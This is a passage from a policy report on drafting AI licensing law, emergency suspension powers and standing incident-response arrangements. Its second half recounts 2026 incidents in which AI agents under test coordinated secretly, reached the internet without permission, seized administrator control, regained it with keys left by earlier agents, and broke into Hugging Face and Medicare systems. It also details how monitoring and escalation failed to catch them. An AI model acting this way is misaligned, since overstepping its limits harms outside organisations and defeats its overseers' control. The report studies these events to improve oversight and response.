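A licensing rule makes it unlawful to do something, such as releasing a frontier model, without official permission. Keeping a draft of such a rule costs almost nothing. But unlike a detector, which its owner can switch on, the draft has no force until a legislature enacts it. Legislatures are only occasionally willing to pass demanding rules for a new technology, and the main reason to write the rule early is to have it ready when they are.

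### Short openings after a crisis

Chatham House, a London research institute on international affairs, published work in 2026 on how a crisis might lead governments to regulate AI. It argues that rare, highly visible shocks can break political deadlocks, but that the opportunity passes as attention shifts, interest groups regroup or another crisis begins. Governments in a crisis also tend to speed up existing mechanisms and seldom create new ones.

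Its three main cases turned out very differently. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to act, and far-reaching banking rules followed. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. COVID-19 killed millions of people but led to few lasting international arrangements. The cases suggest that a bigger disaster doesn't reliably bring better rules, though three cases are too few to show how often having a draft ready affects the outcome.

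Chatham House therefore recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements, which negotiators draft in calm periods and leave for later approval. Under its proposal, negotiators must settle the scope, main obligations and approach to enforcement beforehand. The rest should come in separable parts that governments can adapt to the crisis and amend later. Existing bodies should be ready to enforce the agreement.

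### Two earlier drafts and what became of them

Chatham House's example concerns hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that strongly warm the climate. A US-led draft to cut their use under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The amendment kept the draft's basic design, in which countries reduce HFCs in steps under a treaty that already had enforcement arrangements, and rich countries start first. Negotiators changed the timetable a good deal. The final text splits developing countries into two groups, one freezing its use in 2024 and the other in 2028, while most rich countries must cut to 15% of their baseline by 2036.

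This is good evidence for settling the structure early and leaving the numbers to be set later. It is weaker evidence about crises, because no sudden disaster produced the agreement. The draft went unused for years until enough governments wanted it.

The US Treasury's "Break the Glass" plan is a closer precedent for what an AI planner would want. In April 2008, five months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Treasury officials Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel wrote a memo on what the government could do if banks ran short of capital. Their main option was to buy about $500 billion of mortgage-related assets. The alternatives included insuring the assets and buying shares in the banks.

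In September 2008 the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled assets. Its request was about three pages long and would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions. The House voted down the first full bill on 29 September. The law that passed on 3 October kept the power to buy assets and added an insurance programme, court review, oversight bodies and limits on executive pay. Within two weeks the Treasury said it would buy up to $250 billion of bank shares, and in November it dropped its plan to buy the assets directly.

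The memo's main option became law, but the Treasury then used one of the alternatives. It could do this because the law defined troubled assets to include any financial instrument that the Treasury secretary judged necessary to buy for financial stability. A similarly broad power in AI rules would let officials change tools if the first one didn't suit the crisis. Legislators will want safeguards in return, and it is better to write those in advance than during the crisis.

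### What officials can license

Officials can license a developer, a model, a deployment or an auditor.

- A *developer licence* lets a company train frontier models at all. Officials would issue only a few, but a company with a good record could still produce a dangerous model.
- A *model licence* approves one model, and it can apply before anyone uses the model, including the developer's own staff. This is the only kind that would clearly have reached the unreleased models that broke into Hugging Face. It also requires the most testing.
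- A *deployment licence* approves one way of releasing a model. Officials might allow a hosted service with safeguards and refuse publication of the weights. It doesn't cover what happens inside the company.
- An *auditor licence* approves the organisations that check developers. On its own it stops no model.

Registration is weaker than any of these. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, would require a large developer to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee in order to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. But the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing a company that has filed correctly.

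### Seven clauses

A licensing regime that is ready to use needs at least seven clauses. For each clause, the table separates the choices a drafter can settle now from those better left to officials, who can revise rules more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

| Clause | Settle in the draft | Leave to later rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The harms in question; first thresholds; a power to move them up or down | Current figures; the list of dangerous capabilities |
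| Which authority decides | One named official and one technical body, with a budget | Staffing and the choice of outside laboratories |
| What evidence it needs | Access to models, records and staff; who pays | Test methods and pass marks |
| Time limits | A deadline, and what happens if officials miss it | Shorter deadlines for minor updates |
| Emergency suspension | The finding required and the maximum length | The exact restriction, fitted to the case |
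| Appeal | The court, its standard of review, and whether the order stands meanwhile | Hearing procedures |
| Expiry | An end date and the vote needed to renew | Nothing |

Several American texts already contain some of these clauses. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the closest to a deployment licence. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and could not deploy a model unless they complied. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. It is not quite a licence, because a developer would comply by taking part and handing over information, whatever the test results.

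Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would license auditors, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the FRONTIER Act came from the draft's frontier provisions. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is a blueprint for federal law. Like the June draft, it relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models.

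| Clause | June draft | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers with yearly revenue over $50m; heavier duties over $500m | Anyone training a model with over 10²⁶ operations; two higher tiers by revenue and spending | The "most capable" models, with no figure |
| Authority | CAISI | Commerce Department | CAISI |
| Evidence | Audits by licensed auditors at least twice a year | The same, for the highest tier only | CAISI evaluation before public release |
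| Time limits | Safety frameworks within a year | Rules within 180 days; safety frameworks within a year | A deadline for CAISI; release allowed if it is late |
| Emergency suspension | None listed by ArentFox Schiff | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | None |
| Appeal | – | A hearing, then a federal court | – |
| Expiry | Transparency and audit duties end after three years | None | CAISI would be permanent |

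### Testing the clauses on cases

A drafter can find gaps in a definition by applying it to a recent incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, would let the Department of Homeland Security order powerful AI systems to be shut down. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill counts only incidents that happen outside structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

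The FRONTIER Act handles this case better because it covers internal use and treats loss of control as a reportable incident. But suspension requires the Commerce Secretary to find an imminent risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face breach caused no harm on that scale, although officials might have argued that the same models could do so next time.

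The White House and OpenAI already disagree about who should judge such a risk. The White House put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating frontier models, while OpenAI would prefer CAISI, a civilian body, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Secretary to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but not to follow the advice. In an emergency, the Secretary, a politician, could therefore suspend a model, or refuse to, against the advice of the department's own AI official. Congress can reasonably choose that arrangement, but it should decide before anyone knows which company is involved.

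The clause on evidence is the hardest to prepare. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's blueprint, notes that there are no accepted ways to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. There are also very few qualified auditors. Khan suggests that, with only about five frontier developers to check, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps sooner and more independently than auditors whom the developers pay. The FRONTIER Act keeps private auditors and makes them immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so the threat of losing their licence would have to keep them careful.

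Leaving a term for officials to define later can also delay a law for years. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later, according to Khan, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. A draft should therefore include a working definition that applies until officials replace it.

### Deadlines that favour one side

OpenAI's blueprint would require an evaluation before release but would not let CAISI block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this makes the requirement weakest when the evaluators are busiest.

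Suppose five developers each submit six model versions a year, and CAISI has two teams that need six weeks per evaluation. The teams can finish roughly 17 of the 30, so the other 13 could be released unevaluated. If a missed deadline meant automatic refusal, the same staff shortage would block 13 models that may be harmless. Khan instead proposes a limited extension, which seems the better default, provided that each model gets only one and the budget grows with the number of submissions.

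Deadlines also determine how soon a new law starts to work. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write their main rules, which is longer than the four months' warning assumed in this report for threats that spread through open-weight models. Officials can't formally propose rules before the law passes, but they can draft them, consult on them informally and test them on past cases. For a regime meant to be held in reserve, draft regulations are probably worth more than another draft bill.

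The Secretary could use the bill's emergency power before those rules are in place. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order and the developer requests a hearing on day 10, the last day allowed. The Secretary must decide by day 40. The order lapses on day 45, which leaves five days to replace it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new written finding each time.

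Courts can hear only constitutional claims until there is a final order, so a developer could lose 45 days of sales before it could bring an ordinary appeal. The federal district court in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, but the order would stay in force while the court considered the case. This delay seems tolerable for a power limited to imminent catastrophes, especially as the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

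Like any licensing rule, the power is of little use once a developer has published a model's weights, because an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them.

### How definitions go out of date

A fixed threshold of training compute ages in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, and the law starts to cover models that are ordinary by then. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, and dangerous models fall below the line. If the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of g each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ when the law passed will need this many t years later:

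10²⁶ / gᵗ

With g = 3, the figure after two years is about 1.1 × 10²⁵, or a ninth of the threshold. That value of g is an assumption, but it is close to the rate implied by Mosaic's claim to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the cost after two years. Cheaper hardware explains part of that drop in cost.

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the compute threshold to exempt ordinary models, but could never lower it to cover dangerous models trained with less compute. The same clause requires them to consider better algorithms, which are mainly a reason to lower the threshold. Officials would review it at least every two years, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. The emergency power would also leave out dangerous models below the threshold, unless they were later models derived from one already under an order.

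A threshold in dollars, by contrast, loosens every year as computing gets cheaper, even if no one changes it. The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices. At the $3 an hour per accelerator assumed earlier, and 400 trillion useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, while 10²⁶ operations cost about $208 million. Today the dollar test would therefore cover smaller training runs than the compute test. Once computing costs less than half as much, the dollar test will cover only larger ones.

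Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, but it doesn't measure danger. The FRONTIER Act puts a company in its middle tier only if it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A company that had spent $20 billion and earned $40 million would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. Under the June draft, it would not count as a frontier developer. A laboratory that gives its models away or hasn't started selling them could be in this position.

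Tested capability is the closest measure of what the law is meant to control. It stays meaningful when training gets cheaper, and it can catch a small model with a dangerous skill. But the result depends heavily on the test. Kimi K3 showed that a model can fail at browser exploits and still manage a network attack, so a law should not rely on a single test. A relative definition, such as models that match the current best, never needs its threshold updated, but it stops covering last year's models even though they are as dangerous as before.

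The most durable design would probably combine a compute threshold with testing. The threshold would be easy to apply, and a developer whose model exceeded it would have to notify officials and accept testing. The test results would then determine any heavier duties. Officials would also need the power to raise or lower the threshold, and to include a model below it if they publish their reasons. The appeal clause becomes more important because these powers give officials more discretion.

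### Whether licensing already exists in practice

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the American government started licensing frontier models in the summer of 2026 without a law. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. The administration approved a broad launch in July, according to an Axios report that the Center cites. By early August officials had reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models, but they did not publish it.

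The administration's executive order of 2 June disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". By the administration's account, companies that show their models to the government do so by choice.

The two positions are less contradictory than they look, because the disclaimer limits only what that section of the order authorises, and the Commerce Department used export controls, which are a separate power. The Center, a progressive think tank strongly critical of the administration, makes a good case that OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic when it agreed to the request. But one compulsory withdrawal and one request are limited evidence of a system. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its stronger complaint is that companies have no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal.

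The episode also supports drafting rules early. A government without a suitable power will use whichever one it has, and export controls were not written for this purpose. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still use other powers by giving a different reason, such as foreign policy, so the clause would limit this practice but not prevent it.

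### The law in December 2026

Congress had enacted none of these federal proposals by the beginning of December. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Hugging Face breach was the kind of shock that is supposed to make legislation possible, and sponsors introduced both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors could move quickly because they already had the June text. Yet neither bill had passed four months later, so having a draft ready evidently saves writing time but does much less to help a bill pass.

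The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the new members arrive. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects more proposals but considers their scope and timing uncertain while different parties control Congress and the White House. One such proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

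States have gone further. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Both rely mainly on published safety plans and incident reports, and let the developer decide whether to release a model. Khan lists both, along with Illinois's SB 315, among the recent or pending measures on which OpenAI would base a federal law. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, despite industry opposition (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In Utah, a frontier bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

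Much of the fight in Congress is about whether federal law should override these state laws. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The bar would apply from enactment, but the federal duties would take effect later. Even if officials licensed the first auditor as soon as their rules were due, the largest developers would not have to hire one until about 18 months after enactment. The word "new" leaves unclear whether the bar covers existing state laws. If courts decided that it did, developers could spend much of that time under neither set of rules. Khan sees the same danger in OpenAI's blueprint.

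A simple remedy is to let each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty starts. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

### Objections to drafting early

Many people worry that laws passed in a crisis go too far and then stay in force. Expiry dates are the usual safeguard, but their record is mixed. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act. The dates forced a debate, but in 2006 Congress made 14 of the provisions permanent.

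Limiting each use of a power may work better than setting an expiry date for the whole law. The FRONTIER Act requires a written finding, notice to Congress within three days and stated conditions for lifting the order. But it allows unlimited renewals, so a secretary could keep a model off the market by writing a new finding every 90 days. Requiring a vote of Congress after the second renewal would help. The Center for American Progress similarly wants Congress to be able to override such restrictions. Writing the law in calm conditions would also help, though only partly, as the Treasury's three-page request suggests.

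Licensing can also protect existing licence holders. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that large technology companies will shape rules meant to restrain them, because they are well organised and the public is not. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth at the point where a start-up reaches the frontier. To address this, the FRONTIER Act sets tiers, and licensed audits would start only when a company had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over three years, which few start-ups will have done. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defends the Act by saying that it focuses on only a handful of companies (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

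Tiers deal fairly well with the cost of compliance, but they don't limit developers' influence over the tests. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods with the developers, and a company that helps to define a dangerous result can favour its own way of working. Published methods, outside validation and a final decision by public officials would reduce that advantage, but they can't remove it while most of the experts work for the companies.

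Dickinson's deeper objection is that attempts to "future-proof" the law misunderstand what law is for. He says new technologies from the printing press onwards have caused wonder, then fear, then legislation that proved brittle. He argues that lawmakers can't know enough to write detailed rules for a technology that is still changing, and that revising rules takes agencies so long that they stop trying. He would rely on general law, such as tort, contract and criminal law, which judges adapt case by case.

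Legislators can partly meet this objection by putting general standards in the statute and details in rules that officials can revise. But Dickinson expects revision to fail, and the one-way threshold in the FRONTIER Act is a fair example of a brittle rule. His alternative is sound for harms that a court can compensate. It is much less convincing for a catastrophe, because a judgment after the event can't undo mass deaths and a bankrupt developer couldn't pay for them.

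His argument helps governments decide which parts of a licensing regime to keep in reserve. A short emergency power with a high threshold for use, court oversight and an end date depends on far fewer predictions about technology than a detailed licensing code for every frontier model. Much of that code would need rewriting before anyone used it. Governments would do best to finish drafting the emergency power and keep the code as an outline, while regularly revising the test methods and draft regulations.

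## Standing arrangements for responding to AI incidents

Officials can use an emergency power to suspend a model only if somebody notices a problem and tells them. Standing incident-response arrangements cover that work, and consist mostly of agreements about who calls whom, how serious an event must be before people act, and who may order a system to stop. A response normally has eight steps: detecting the incident, reporting it, deciding who leads, containing it, preserving the evidence, warning others, recovering, and reviewing what happened. Expert teams help with several of these steps, but even a good team loses days if it must first negotiate access to the logs.

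Two incidents from 2026 show where the time goes. OpenAI's agents caused both, by going outside the limits of their training or tests.

### Hugging Face: from first sign to disclosure

The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives its own side of the Hugging Face attack, which begins two months before the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in training start leaving messages for each other on an internal server meant only to supply software |
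| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
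| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing its source |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find a match |
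| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Dubach's blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which summarises Hugging Face's later timeline, gives the date on which the company cut off access. When Hugging Face first noticed the agents is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests it detected the attack on Saturday 11 July. But Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week".

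### Medicare: 84 days

On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the company learnt of this in August, while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, 84 days after the access, it reported this to the government by e-mailing a publicly listed address. OpenAI says the agent saw no personal health records.

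Of the 84 days, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 to notice the breach, depending on when in August it did so, and the remaining 10 to 40 to report it. A strict reporting deadline could therefore have cut the total by less than half. Anyone else was unlikely to have found the breach sooner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it might never have come to light without the e-mail (ACS's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

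Kwon told the hearing that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that staff saw the incident as a technical problem and looked for technical people to tell, so they told no minister. Both reactions are ordinary, and an agreement made in advance has to override them. The simplest way to do this is to require a short first report at a fixed time, in which "not yet known" is an acceptable answer. OpenAI says it now notifies victims before it fully understands an incident. It also monitors training in real time, and in the week before the hearing it told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

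### Detecting an incident and grading it

On 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had an alert and knew which test had caused it. They seem to have lacked a rule for judging how serious it was. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and it is now writing severity levels for this kind of behaviour. The warning signs will include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

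The next table is an example of such a scale, set against the dates in OpenAI's account.

| Sign | Action agreed beforehand | When it happened | When OpenAI staff noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents coordinate or use the internet without permission | On-call responder pauses the run and tells a safety lead | 12 May | About 26 May |
| Agents take administrator control of a company system | All related runs stop; restarting needs senior approval | 26 June | 5 July |
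| Agents enter another organisation's systems | The developer tells that organisation within a day | 11 July, at Hugging Face | 20 July |

Staff noticed each sign 9 to 14 days late, so a severity scale would have been of limited help without better monitoring. OpenAI already had some of that monitoring in its products' automatic review system, but nobody had connected it to the tests. When OpenAI later ran the system on records of the attack, it flagged many of the dangerous actions.

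The company also failed to share information internally. One team saw the agents' messages in May, and responders saw them again on 27 June. Yet in early July, the leaders of incident response did not know that the message board existed or how much it mattered. A company needs an internal contact list as much as an external one, and the list should include the types of findings that staff must pass on even if they look harmless.

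### Reporting it and deciding who leads

A contact list needs a named person or duty desk for each organisation, a backup, and a national agency that receives a copy. OpenAI had no such contact for Medicare, which is why its warning went to a general inbox. Someone also has to be on duty at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes about five full-time people once leave is included. A town council can't afford that and would have to share a duty desk with others.

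The people on the list should also agree what information they will exchange. OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in touch on 17 July, but only about whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies then matched their findings in less than a day. If they had agreed to share such details at first contact, they might have made the match up to three days earlier, although it is unclear when Hugging Face found the server's name.

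Responders should be able to talk without using the network under attack. By 12 July the agents had working credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, so they may have been able to read the responders' messages. A few phones and accounts unconnected to the company's systems would solve this cheaply.

Deciding who leads the response is harder when the victim doesn't know who attacked it. A workable default is for the victim to lead on its own systems and the national cyber agency to coordinate everyone else, with the developer joining as soon as anyone suspects its model was involved. OpenAI now plans to specify who within the company may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

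### Stopping the system and keeping the evidence

On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and by 14:43 the agents had read 956 entries in OpenAI's store of passwords and keys. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. An on-call responder therefore needs the authority to stop a run and explain the decision afterwards.

A needless stop costs little compared with a real incident. At the $3 an hour per accelerator assumed earlier, pausing a run on 10,000 accelerators for six hours wastes $180,000, if staff can resume it from a saved copy. ACS reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing just to search its records for other breaches.

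Stopping a run does not remove the model, because a developer keeps many saved versions and may have trained other models from it. On 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the models concerned. It stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives on 25 July, then found and shut down one more version on 29 July. A register listing every copy, who uses it and who can switch it off would have shortened that search. If the developer refuses to stop, officials need the kind of suspension power described in the previous section.

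Responders should copy evidence before anyone deletes or rebuilds anything, and must keep the copy where no agent can reach it. OpenAI's responders did the first part well, preserving the compromised server's storage on 5 July. The files they preserved from the outside storage account later produced the match with Hugging Face. But on 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in readable storage, and used them to regain administrator control.

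The outside account belonged to a customer of another company, which OpenAI does not name. Responders can lose days asking such a company for logs, or find that it has already deleted them. Contracts with cloud and storage providers should specify how long the provider keeps logs, who may request them in an emergency and how quickly the provider must respond.

OpenAI's search of the logs covered about 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes, and used around 7,000 specialised chips. The daily cost works out at about $3 per chip per hour, the same as the assumed price of an accelerator. Few governments could search that much data at short notice without reserved compute.

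### Warning others, recovering and reviewing

Warnings went out at very different speeds. OpenAI told the maker of the server software about the first serious flaw on 6 July, a day after finding the damage, because software companies have long-established practices for reporting flaws. It had no similar practice for telling a government that an agent had strayed into its website. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Warnings also let other developers search their own records. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and told the Australian inquiry it had found no similar breaches of the country's government sites.

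OpenAI came closest to preventing the attack during recovery. It had taken the server offline on 5 July, rebuilt it and closed the flaws it knew of. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server the next day. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of this activity during the weeks when the messages and internet access were available, which may be why its agents looked for a new way to do the same things. Because rebuilding a server doesn't change what a model has learnt, somebody outside the testing team should confirm before a restart that the model stays within its limits in a more tightly sealed environment.

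A company under review should not set the scope of the review after the incident. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its agents' behaviour, but only from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the decision of 27 June, the compromise that responders found on 5 July and the whole response from 19 July. OpenAI has published the only full account of those events. A standing agreement could require reviewers to cover everything from the first recorded sign of an incident to the last repair.

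### What earlier agreements would have saved

The figures below are upper limits, since an agreement may not work perfectly and some of the delays overlap.

| Agreement | Delay it addresses | Most it could have saved |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a run when agents coordinate without permission | 27 June to 19 July | 22 days |
| On-call staff may stop a test at once | 12:03 to 17:37 on 19 July | 5½ hours |
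| Hugging Face and OpenAI exchange technical details at first contact | 17 to 20 July | 3 days |
| Register of every copy of a model | 20 to 29 July | 9 days |
| Regular searches of agents' logs for outside access (Medicare) | 18 June to August | 44 to 74 days |
| Tell the victim within 72 hours (Medicare) | August to 10 September | 7 to 37 days |

Only the first of these would probably have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, but it is also the least certain, because staff might have restarted the tests within days, as they did in July. The others would mostly have reduced uncertainty. Hugging Face had already cut off access by the time the two companies could have found the match, but it spent a week investigating an unknown attacker and had reported the intrusion to the police. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether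 Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

### Reporting duties and what they leave undone

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, points out that California, New York and the European Union require developers to report AI incidents, but that "reporting is not response". No American federal plan sets out what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

Deadlines for reporting AI incidents vary by jurisdiction. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

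None of these deadlines would have saved time in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI went public the day after it made the connection. They might have saved time in the Medicare case if the breach had been reportable. Under California's definition, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and neither incident did. The definition also covers some models that deceive their developer, but mostly outside tests. If a law requires reports only after injuries, it will exclude the near misses from which responders could learn most.

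The other weakness is in the agency that receives the report. It needs someone who understands the report, a severity level to assign, a list of others to warn and the authority to demand more information. Without these, it can do little more than file the report. A government introducing a reporting requirement should therefore write the duty officer's instructions at the same time and test them with a mock report on a weekend.

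OpenAI now favours mandatory reporting, which Australia is considering. In September the company acknowledged that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour in training, testing or use, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that a legal framework would set "clear expectations". A company under investigation has an obvious interest in sounding cooperative, but the point is reasonable, because staff who must choose their own standard during an incident will tend to delay reporting.

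### Six designs for preparedness

American proposals of this kind go back at least to 2024. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) works through three scenarios: an AI system escapes control, a foreign state steals a model's weights, and users get round a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. In the first, worried employees at the AI company don't know whom in government to contact. The paper's ten recommendations include a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, auditors stationed inside AI companies, written triggers for emergency plans, regular drills and a clear division of work between agencies.

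In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for sharing information about cyber incidents that involve AI. CISA had tried out the ideas in two tabletop exercises with companies and agencies in 2024. The playbook lists the details a company should send and explains what CISA will do with them. Sharing is voluntary, and companies can only share incidents they have recognised as such.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), deals most directly with the kind of failure that occurred on 27 June. It found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on which warning signs matter. It recommends a shared definition, escalation procedures that developers practise regularly, and containment measures that work quickly. It also warns that detection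 depends heavily on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued a guide in September 2025 for companies that provide generative AI services. It grades incidents by severity and describes what a provider should do before, during and after one. This gives Chinese companies a common scale, which the American designs mostly recommend but don't provide. But the guide covers services, so it probably doesn't apply to an unreleased model that a developer is testing internally.

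*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concentrates on the links between organisations. It recommends having AI companies help update CISA's playbooks, running joint exercises with industry and non-profits, creating a permanent way to review incidents, and talking with other countries, including adversaries, about responding in real time. It also recommends that officials plan for compulsory information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail. That was sensible, given that companies largely chose when the public learnt about both 2026 incidents.

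The most recent design, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), would add a preparedness programme to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The Defense Department would run classified and unclassified exercises, write plans for coordinating with AI developers and owners of computing clusters in a crisis, and identify gaps in its own legal authority. Representative Pat Harrigan's text is dated 16 June 2026, before either incident became public. It is unclear whether the House voted on it, so a planner should treat it as a proposal.

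The amendment's best feature is its search for gaps in authority, since legal authority caused so much trouble in the computing-reserve exercise. But the Pentagon is an odd choice to handle incidents like these two, in which the agents accidentally damaged a private company and a foreign health agency, and the most important decisions fell to a developer's on-call staff. Of the six designs, the RAND recommendations would have helped most with the first incident. The contact arrangements in the 2024 proposals would have helped most with the second, if Australia had adopted something similar. None of the evidence shows how well any of the designs works in a real emergency.

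### The US–China incident channel

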